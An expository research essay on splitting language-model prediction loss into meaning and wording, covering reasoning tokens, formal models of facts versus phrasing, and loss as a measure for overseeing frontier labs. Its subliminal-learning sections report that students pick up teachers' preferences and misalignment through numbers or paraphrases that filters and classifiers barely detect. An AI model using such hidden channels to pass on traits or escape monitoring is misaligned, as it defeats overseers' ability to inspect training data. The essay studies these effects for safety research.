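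The word "wait" may be more a sign that a model is changing direction than the cause of the change. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features of a model's internal state just before "wait" that influence whether it then starts again, recalls information, or checks its work. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" before a sudden rise in the probability of the model's answer from uses after the rise, when the model is only reviewing that answer.

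A fixed list of stylistic tokens therefore can't isolate the stylistic component. It would include "Okay" whether the word led to a solution or to a new question, and "wait" whether it preceded a correction or a review. Putting these words on a list of reasoning tokens instead would count their stylistic uses as reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens where the base and trained models differed strongly, even though the models hardly differed at most of its occurrences. Some swaps that changed the outcome were between words a human reader would consider interchangeable. A list can suggest which tokens to examine, but an analyst would have to test each word's effect in its context, and repeat the tests for each model.

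### Whether reasoning is a separate component

Some researchers divide tokens into knowledge and reasoning instead of meaning and style. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) treats low-entropy tokens as knowledge and high-entropy tokens as logic during training, and sets different limits on how far each kind may change. That may be useful for training, but it would be a poor way to divide the loss. A model that does not know where someone was born will have high entropy at the name of the city, so this method would count a gap in knowledge as logic.

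*RLP* (2025) offers a more precise definition. Before predicting the next token of an ordinary text, a model writes a short chain of reasoning, and the researchers measure how much this raises the token's log probability compared with a prediction made without it:

gain from reasoning = loss without reasoning − loss with reasoning

If a text contains "17 × 24 = 408" and the model gives "408" a probability of 0.1 immediately but 0.9 after working it out, the loss falls by 2.303 − 0.105 ≈ 2.20 nats. Researchers can average this reduction over any text, and RLP uses it as a reward in training.

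In this example, the gain is a reduction in the semantic component, because the model has become better at predicting which number the text will give. In a poem, working out a rhyme in advance could reduce the stylistic component instead. The gain is therefore not a third component alongside these two. Its size also depends on how much the model can do without writing anything down. A better model might give "408" a probability of 0.9 immediately, in which case its gain would be close to zero. The gain would also be close to zero for a model that could not multiply at all.

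A token's own loss also does not show how the token affects later ones. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates what a model learns by predicting a token from what it learns by using that token as context, and finds that the two can favour opposite tokens. "Okay" is an extreme example of this difference when a model generates text, because predicting it adds less than 2 nats to the loss, once, while having it in the context changes thousands of later tokens. Loss on ordinary text would capture little of this effect, because the model does not choose how that text begins. Two models with the same pretraining loss could therefore differ greatly in how often they begin a response in a way that leads to the right answer.

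## Mathematical models that split loss into form and knowledge

Researchers who compare a model before and after training still have to judge which differences concern meaning. Theorists can avoid that judgement by defining an artificial source that chooses what to say and then how to say it, and calculating how the loss of a model trained on its output would divide between the two. This division is exact, but it applies to real text only as far as real text resembles the source. Other theorists rearrange the formula for the loss into terms that sum to the total for any text and any model. These terms require no assumptions about the source, but they may be unrelated to meaning or wording.

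### Choosing a fact, then a wording

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, define a source of this kind, which they call the syntax-knowledge model. To produce a sentence, the source draws a fact, such as Alice's date of birth, then draws a wording that suits this kind of fact, such as "was born on" or "entered the world on", and combines the two. Pan and colleagues use "syntax" for any variation that leaves the meaning unchanged, including the choice of synonym or of active or passive voice, so their syntactic part corresponds to the stylistic component.

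The wordings depend on a fixed number of parameters, however much text the source produces, while the stock of facts keeps growing. Facts belong to clusters, and each new sentence either returns to an old cluster or starts a new one, much as a restaurant customer joins an occupied table or sits at an empty one. This is the Pitman–Yor Chinese restaurant process. In its simplest form, after *n* sentences that drew on *K* clusters,

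probability of returning to a cluster used *c* times = (*c* − *α*) / *n*

probability of starting a new cluster = *αK* / *n*

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *α* is 2/3 and ten sentences have drawn on four clusters. A cluster used five times has a 43 percent chance of supplying the next sentence, and a cluster used once has a 3 percent chance. The chance of a new cluster is 27 percent. Popular clusters tend to stay popular, so in the long run a few are very common and a great many are rare.

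Pan and colleagues also assume that every sentence corresponds to exactly one pair of fact and wording. The model's error therefore splits into a part for the facts and a part for the wordings of each fact, just as the divergence between two models' answers does.

In a toy example, every sentence in the source text is about a birth date. Alice appears in 90 percent of sentences and Bob in 10 percent, and each sentence uses one of two wordings, chosen at random. A new model has the right frequencies for the two names, but it assigns equal probability to 100 dates for each person and to 1,000 word patterns for each sentence.

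| What the model has learned | Loss on facts (nats) | Loss on wording (nats) | Total per sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how often each name appears | 4.930 | 6.908 | 11.838 |
| Also the two wordings | 4.930 | 0.693 | 5.623 |
| Also Alice's birth date | 0.786 | 0.693 | 1.479 |
| Also Bob's birth date | 0.325 | 0.693 | 1.018 |

Learning the two wordings lowers the loss by log 500, or 6.215 nats, on every sentence. Learning either birth date lowers it by log 100, or 4.605 nats, but only on sentences about that person, so Alice's date lowers the average loss by 4.145 nats and Bob's by 0.461. The model also sees an example of the wordings in every sentence but Bob's date in only one in ten. A model with room for only one date should store Alice's, because Bob's takes up as much space and lowers the average loss by only a ninth as much.

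For the full model, Pan and colleagues prove that an ideal learner's average error per sentence, after *N* sentences, is at most about

*A* / *N*^(1−*α*) + *B* / *N*

where *A* depends on how complicated the facts are and *B* on how complicated the wordings are. The formula omits logarithmic factors. With *α* at 2/3, a thousand times as much text shrinks the wording term by a factor of 1,000 but the factual term by a factor of only 10. An upper limit cannot by itself show that learning facts is slow. In a simpler version of the model, which leaves out wording and treats facts as pairs of questions and answers, they also prove a lower limit that shrinks at the same slow rate.

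The proof splits the model's error into components but does not split the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. Pan and colleagues illustrate this entropy with different phrasings of one fact. Facts also contribute to it. The last row of the table shows a remaining loss of 0.325 nats on facts, because nobody can predict whether the next sentence will be about Alice or Bob.

### What the experiments confirm

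To test the theory, Pan and colleagues invented 400,000 people with six attributes each, such as a university and an employer, and wrote 50 templates for each attribute. Some people appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The researchers trained models with 3.4 million to 253 million parameters on the resulting text.

When how often each person appeared followed a power law, the loss also fell as a power law, both with more data and with larger models. Small models learned facts about only the people who appeared most often, and larger ones learned about progressively rarer people. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they appeared fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data. When every person appeared equally often, the loss instead stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size, and then dropped sharply.

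This is good evidence that models learn facts in order of frequency, at least when the facts are this simple. The evidence that they learn wording first is weaker. Early in training, the loss fell for common and rare people alike, which Pan and colleagues interpret as the model learning syntax. But they did not measure the loss on wording separately, and learning general statistics about the population would also lower the loss for everyone. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with biographies, models learned how common each birthplace was before they learned where anyone was born. Pan and colleagues' own small models also learned a statistic about content rather than wording, naming the right city for about 7 percent of employers by always answering New York.

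Another experiment suggests that wording and facts compete for a model's capacity. Pan and colleagues taught new facts to models that had already learned a set of facts, either as questions and answers or in the format of the original text. The models learned all the new facts either way. In a model filled to capacity, accuracy on the old facts was 89.9 percent after training on questions and answers and 94.5 percent after training in the original format. In a model filled to half its capacity, the format made almost no difference. Pan and colleagues think the unfamiliar question-and-answer format used up capacity that had held facts.

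They also trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The loss again followed power laws, and comparison with the artificial data suggested that the frequencies of facts in real text follow a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5 (an *α* of 2/3 corresponds to 1.5). Smaller models also failed on questions about less popular things. These results fit the theory, but they concern only total loss and question answering. The experiment could not check how the loss on real web pages divides between form and knowledge, because nobody knows which pair of fact and wording lies behind each page.

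### Splitting the loss by rank

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss without any assumption about the source. For each token in a text, they count how many other tokens the model considered more probable. This count, the rank-based error *e*, is 0 if the correct token was the model's first choice and 1 if it was the second. They then compute four quantities:

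- *p*(*e*) is the share of tokens with error *e*.
- *Q*(*e*) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens with that error.
- *C* is the sum of *Q*(*e*) over all values of *e*.
- *q*(*e*) is *Q*(*e*) / *C*, so that the values of *q* add up to 1.

Grouping the tokens by error and rearranging the average loss gives

loss = −Σ *p*(*e*) log *p*(*e*) + Σ *p*(*e*) log [*p*(*e*) / *q*(*e*)] − log *C*

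The first term, error-entropy, measures how widely the ranks vary. The second, self-alignment, is the KL divergence between the error frequencies and the rescaled probabilities. The third contains log *C*, which Yan and colleagues call confidence. Confidence tends to rise when the model concentrates its probability on its top choices, and higher confidence lowers the loss.

Suppose a text has four tokens. The model ranks three of them first, with a probability of 0.5 each, and the fourth second, with a probability of 0.25. For ranks one and two, *p* is then 0.75 and 0.25, and *q* is 2/3 and 1/3. *C* is 0.75. Error-entropy (0.562 nats), self-alignment (0.016) and −log *C* (0.288) add up to the average loss of 0.866 nats.

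Yan and colleagues computed these terms for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, spanning five orders of magnitude in size. The table shows how well a power law in model size fits each quantity across all 32. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and a score near 0 means size explains almost none of the variation.

| Quantity | Wikipedia | C4 (web text) | GitHub (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
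| Total loss | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Error-entropy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Self-alignment | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper's main text gives higher scores for confidence, but the highest is only 0.21. Yan and colleagues conclude that error-entropy is the only part that truly follows a power law. The results are more mixed within single model families. Self-alignment also fits well among the Qwen models, scoring 0.85 to 0.95, and total loss on C4 fits slightly better than error-entropy does among the Pythia models.

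Error-entropy makes up nearly 90 percent of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts. A simpler explanation is that no model's expected loss can fall below the entropy of the text. Error-entropy also has a lower limit, because even a perfect predictor would rank the writer's word sometimes first and sometimes second or third.

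None of the three terms is stylistic or semantic. The fourth token in the example could be "large" where the model preferred "big", which is an error of wording, or "Paris" where the model preferred "Lyon", which is an error of fact. If the ranks and probabilities are the same, all three terms are identical in both cases.

Yan and colleagues consider error-entropy the best measure of whether a model can tell right tokens from wrong ones. It has the advantage of depending only on the correct token's rank, so rescaling a model's probabilities does not change it. But it measures how much the ranks vary, not how good they are. A model that ranked the correct token fifth every time would have an error-entropy of zero.

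### Learnable structure and noise

A text contains patterns that a model can learn and details that it can never predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two for a learner with limited computing time. Among all programs that can predict the data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

length of the program + expected loss on the data

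with both measured in bits. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, which represents the structure that the learner can extract. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, which looks like noise to that learner. A longer program is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more than its additional length.

The time limit matters because some data look random only to a learner with limited computing time. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but no fast learner can predict its output without the starting value. Finzi and colleagues prove that this output has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

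Nobody can search through all programs, so the estimates come from neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. Suppose the loss on five successive batches of a million tokens is 5, 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3 bits per token. The area above 3 is 3.7 million bits. If the loss on another data set drops from 5 to 3 after the first batch and stays there, the area is only 2 million bits, although the final loss is the same. A more rigorous method trains a second model on the first one's output and adds up the divergences between them. It usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods rank data sets similarly.

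With the rigorous method, web text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, which had more than small images did. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact values of pixels. Even for text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

Epiplexity separates structure from noise, and each can include both meaning and wording. In the Alice and Bob example, a large enough data set would make the birth dates and the two wordings worth storing, so they would all be structure. The noise would be the remaining 1.018 nats per sentence, of which 0.325 is semantic and 0.693 stylistic. Finzi and colleagues' own examples of noise include the randomly generated keys in configuration files, which few people would call style.

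Their chess experiment shows that a higher loss can accompany more useful learning. They trained some models on games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games with the final position first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game reached that position. It produced a higher loss but also more epiplexity. After finetuning, the models trained on it matched the others at chess puzzles and were considerably better at judging which side had the advantage.

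The effect of order also complicates measuring the semantic and stylistic components with separate models. The product rule holds for a single model's probabilities, whichever part comes first. For learners with limited time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the total can depend on the order, provided that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes. If an analyst trains one model to predict a text's meaning and another to predict its wording from that meaning, their two losses need not add up to the loss of an ordinary left-to-right model.

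Zhong and colleagues instead start from meaning. They derive the entropy of text from a hierarchy in which a document divides into chunks of related meaning, which divide into smaller chunks. Such a theory could predict the total entropy correctly without splitting it into the two components. Their measurement with a language model is also a total, so a match between prediction and measurement would not show how much of the entropy comes from wording.

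### Many divisions with the same total

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, object to splitting a score into semantic and stylistic terms. They discuss systems that rewrite a sentence in another style while keeping its content. If such a system's score is the sum of a content term and a style term, very different rewrites can have similar totals, because a better score on one term can offset a worse score on the other. For example, if sentiment counts as style, "this place has average candy" and "that fella sells awful caramels" might get similar scores as rewrites of "this place has great candy".

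Their argument is not about prediction loss, but prediction loss has the same problem in a purer form, because every way of grouping strings gives components that add up to the same total. Suppose a model gives "great candy" and "great sweets" a probability of 0.3 each, and "awful candy" and "awful sweets" 0.2 each. The loss on "great candy" is 1.204 nats, and it can divide in at least four ways:

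| What counts as meaning | Semantic component (nats) | Stylistic component (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| The noun | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Both | 1.204 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.204 |

The model's probabilities do not favour the first row over the others. Most readers would still choose that row, because "candy" and "sweets" mean much the same and "great" and "awful" do not.

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov propose that style should be "orthogonal" to semantics, in the sense that any style can express any meaning. This requirement rules out some divisions, but both rows here satisfy it because a writer can combine either opinion with either noun. The first row treats the opinion as meaning and the noun as style, and the second row reverses those roles.

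The same ambiguity affects the syntax-knowledge model. One source might choose an opinion as its "fact" and then a noun as its "wording", while another chooses the noun as its "fact" and then the opinion as its "wording". With suitable probabilities, both produce exactly the same sentences equally often, so no one could tell from any amount of text which source wrote it. Pan and colleagues assume that a one-to-one correspondence between sentences and pairs exists, but not that anyone can discover it.

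Their model does treat the two parts differently in one respect, since knowledge keeps growing and syntax does not. An analyst could define knowledge as whatever keeps growing as a collection of text gets larger. This would give a unique division in some cases, but probably not the desired one. New slang would count as knowledge, and a small fixed set of facts, such as the order of the months, could count as syntax.

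Splitting the loss uniquely requires a rule, chosen independently of the model's probabilities, for deciding which strings mean the same thing in a given context. If each string has only one meaning, the rule fixes the probability of each group of strings with the same meaning, and therefore both components of the loss. The entailment test used in semantic entropy provides such a rule for short answers, except where its judgements are inconsistent. A different rule could give a different split.

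Paraphrase data supply only part of a rule. Suppose a collection pairs "great candy" with "great sweets" and "awful candy" with "awful sweets". These pairs rule out the second and third rows of the table, but not the fourth, which puts all four strings in one class. To exclude it, the collection must also include a pair that differs in meaning, such as "great candy" and "awful candy". Most sentences in real text would not appear in any pair, so an analyst would need a way to extend the judgements to them.

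Tikhonov and Yamshchikov note that collections of matched texts avoid the need for separate terms for content and style, but they question whether every such collection defines a style. For example, they ask whether turning "narcissistic" text into "academic" text is a legitimate change of style. If the narcissistic version of a sentence boasts about its author and the academic version does not, whoever paired them has decided that the boast is not part of the meaning.

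## When wording carries information that meaning does not

The definition of meaning determines what the semantic component of the loss leaves out. An overseer interested only in a model's knowledge might measure that component and ignore the rest. This may be unsafe, because the rest can include more than matters of taste. Experiments since 2025 show that a model trained on text from another model can pick up the other model's preferences, even when the text has nothing to do with them. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

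### Preferences learned from lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out references to owls, they finetuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, even though it never saw the instruction.

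The experiment also needs a control student, trained on numbers that the same model wrote without the instruction. If training on numbers were enough to change a model's favourite animal, the control student's favourite would change too. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with this control and extended it to politicians. Their control student, a Qwen2.5-7B model, named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, compared with about 78 percent for the student whose teacher was instructed to love Trump.

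In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often two models named an animal before and after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love that animal. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

| Animal | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
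| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Results varied widely between runs. For tigers in Qwen, the standard deviation was 25.9 percentage points, more than the average. With a teacher instructed to behave maliciously, a judge model classed 29.5 percent of Qwen's answers as misaligned, up from 0.

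"Preference" may be too strong a word for what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when every teacher favours its animal, an experiment can't show whether the student has learned to favour the animal or only learned the concept. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names cats as its least favourite animal, which it might do if it had merely become more likely to mention them.

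### Paraphrases with the same meaning

Whether the owl preference falls in the stylistic or the semantic component of the loss depends on which lists of numbers count as having the same meaning. Any list in the right format satisfies a request for random numbers. If all such lists belong to one meaning class, the choice of numbers is entirely stylistic, and so is whatever the student learned from it. A stricter rule would put every list in its own class, because 412 and 533 are different numbers. The preference would then be in the semantic component, even though nobody reading the numbers could find any reference to owls.

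Gisler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and a control student on paraphrases by the same model without the instruction. For two animals, they repeated the experiment with sentences hostile to the animal, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing."

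| Animal | Increase over control, unrelated sentences | Increase over control, hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | not tested |

If the paraphrases really have the same meaning, they have the same semantic component under any one model, as in the earlier comparisons of paraphrases. The difference between the dolphin student and its control must then have come from the wording.

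The evidence that the meaning stayed the same is good but not conclusive. When a second judge model checked the paraphrases of unrelated sentences that the first had accepted, it rejected about 2 percent of them. Gisler and colleagues inspected some by hand and saw no systematic change in meaning, but they did not have people validate the paraphrases more widely. They also looked for telltale words. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin paraphrases and once in the control set, but each use suited its sentence, and a difference of four among 10,000 paraphrases is tiny.

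### How small the signal is

Liu and colleagues express the signal as a difference between two losses on the same text:

preference gap = log p(text | "you love owls") − average log p(text | neutral instructions)

The average gap over text that the owl-loving teacher wrote equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's predictions with the owl instruction and its predictions with each neutral instruction. This average is therefore positive whenever the owl instruction changes what the teacher writes.

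Suppose at one point in a list, a model with a neutral instruction is equally likely to write 4 or 7, while the owl-loving teacher writes 7 with probability 0.6. The expected gap in loss is 0.020 nats. Ten random three-digit numbers have a total loss of about 69 nats, so the signal is 0.03 percent of the loss on the list. Over 10,000 lists, it adds up to about 200 nats.

This helps explain why the signal is so hard to detect. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from control lists, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. But the classifier judged one list at a time, whereas a student learns from thousands. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a set of lists with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the biased teacher began a list with it. These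 artificial lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in three small Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must also matter. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier work.

The signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the five tokens with the largest gaps in each list accounted for about 67 percent of the total absolute gap for owls and 71 percent for malicious teachers. Schrodi and colleagues had already found that the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this, but notes that finding those positions requires access to the alternative teachers.

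A student's loss on the numbers does not show whether it has acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues trained students with two kinds of optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Both groups of students reached a similarly low loss, but only one group acquired the preference.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. They chose the 10,000 lists with the largest gaps per token, measured with the student, from each teacher's 40,000. This selection should have favoured transfer. The table shows how often each student then named owls.

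| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) develops it for an idealised case with a single training step. The basic argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how each output responds to each weight. Now let the student start from the original weights and take one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. This changes its weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

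Δ · *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The product can't be negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the weights that also produce the teacher's answers about owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the product can be negative.

This argument covers teachers whose weights have changed, but not a teacher that has only received an instruction, which has the same weights as the student. Blank and colleagues studied this second case and found that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along this vector removed more than half of the preference. Adding a model's own vector reliably lowered its loss on its own biased numbers, but adding OLMo's vector raised OLMo's loss on Qwen's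 numbers, so the vector's side effects on numbers seem to be specific to each model.

Students can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting point, but the effect is far weaker. Tang and colleagues compared Pythia students with control students trained on unbiased numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points, which is still more than chance would produce.

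### How general the effect is

Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a third model, Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. The training method matters too. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect grew and then shrank as they added more weights, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full training, but Tang and colleagues found one in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

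The effect can also depend heavily on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when they tested it with the same instruction, but in only 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual one. Anyone who tested it only with the usual instruction would conclude that it had learned nothing about wolves.

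Skills can pass between models as well. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. In an earlier version, accuracy reached 44.1 percent, while a control student stayed at 26.6 percent. The experiment shows that a model can improve at a skill by training on text that does not mention it. The improvement may not have come through the stylistic component, though, because these answers, unlike the paraphrases, could differ in content as well as wording.

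### Rewording a model's reasoning

In these experiments, wording affects a model that trains on the text, but it might also affect a model that only reads the text, including its own written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reasoning helps a model partly through its exact phrasing in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of each piece of reasoning, and the assistant then continued the reasoning and answered. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually gave the answer.

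Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost all of the question sets. Lanham and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reasoning was unlikely to come from information in its phrasing. In terms of the split between style and meaning, the original wording added little information about the answer once the assistant had the meaning of its earlier reasoning.

But on most of these question sets, reasoning gave little benefit that rewording could remove. It raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and changed it by less than 5 points on each of the others. In the published example, both versions also begin with "Let's think step by step", so the test would have missed an effect like that of "Okay" on Olmo's solutions.

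Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled reasoning from 25 models and paired shorter and longer texts that followed the same plan. The extra words made essentially no difference to accuracy in any independently trained reasoning model. When they helped other models, the gain was associated with additional checking. In a separate test, more verbose reasoning improved accuracy in 25 of 32 comparisons, usually by 1 to 4 points, and both the length and the quality of the prose affected accuracy.

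*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) studied an image generator that writes out its reasoning before producing an image. Its images scored 0.88 on a benchmark without reasoning, 1.27 with its own 131 words of reasoning, and 0.83 with filler of the same length. They scored 1.24 with a single sentence from another model that identified what the image should show. This fits Lanham and colleagues' conclusion that content matters more than phrasing, although neither of the newer studies repeats their test.

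All of this is consistent with subliminal learning. A paraphrase can carry information about whether a dolphin-loving or a neutral teacher wrote it, even if both teachers' paraphrases are equally useful for answering a question and therefore lead to the same accuracy.

### Style that readers notice and the rest of the wording

The name "stylistic component" suggests tone, formality or dialect, which readers can hear. But it covers every choice of wording that the meaning leaves open, including choices that no reader would notice. If *s* is the style a reader would recognise in a text, and the text leaves no doubt about it, the product rule divides the stylistic component again:

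−log p(*x* | *m*) = −log p(*s* | *m*) − log p(*x* | *s*, *m*)

The first term on the right is the loss from perceived style, and the second is the loss from residual wording. Suppose a model gives formal style a probability of 0.25 for a message, and gives one wording a probability of 0.001 among all the formal ones. Perceived style then contributes 1.386 nats and residual wording 6.908, so perceived style accounts for only about a sixth of the stylistic component. In a list of random numbers, perceived style contributes almost nothing.

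Most residual wording is probably inconsequential, but its size does not show whether it carries a signal. For example, 69 nats of random numbers look much the same with or without 0.02 nats of information about owls. The preference gap can detect this signal only if the analyst already suspects that it concerns owls and can run the teacher with the right instruction.

What a student model learns from residual wording can later affect the semantic component of its loss. Qwen named owls in 1.1 percent of its answers before training and in 30.7 percent afterwards. If we treat these rates as probabilities, the semantic component of the loss on the answer "owl" fell from 4.51 to 1.18 nats. An overseer who discarded the wording of the training text would see this change in meaning but could not trace its cause.

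## Prediction loss as a measure for overseeing frontier models

Researchers have split the loss only in experiments, but the undivided loss may soon help oversee AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the companies to slow down together, which would require a way to measure how fast they are progressing. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using prediction loss. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly draw on the intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. A measure of progress in that process should therefore give some warning of what later models will be able to do.

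### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published the loss of its base models on held-out code from its own codebase. KIberblick's German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the approximate losses and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. If the losses are in nats, they correspond to the perplexities below.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
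|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects models in the last row to have further capabilities that change the field, but does not know which, and thinks that nobody may be testing for them yet. The urgency comes from what happened in mathematics soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, when solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

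Benchmarks for specific tasks go out of date quickly because models soon reach the top scores, while loss has remained a consistent measure for years. Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and the industry would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

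Pachocki's post names four difficulties:

1. Each laboratory measures loss on its own data, so their values are not directly comparable.
2. A loss does not indicate which tasks a model can do.
3. Training a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering the loss of its base model.
4. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and close to the floor a small improvement could correspond to a large jump in ability.

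The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text. If the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.60 nats per token, a model whose loss fell from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve its remaining error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the entropy were 0.30, the same drop would remove only 17 percent of the error. Nobody can measure this entropy, so nobody can tell how large an improvement a limit prevents.

### The acceleration in 2026

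METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

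Going from 0.76 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take five to six months at the faster rate and about three years at the earlier rate. A limit in that range is therefore urgent only if the faster rate continues.

In the older part of the curve, as thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. The steep fall began with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

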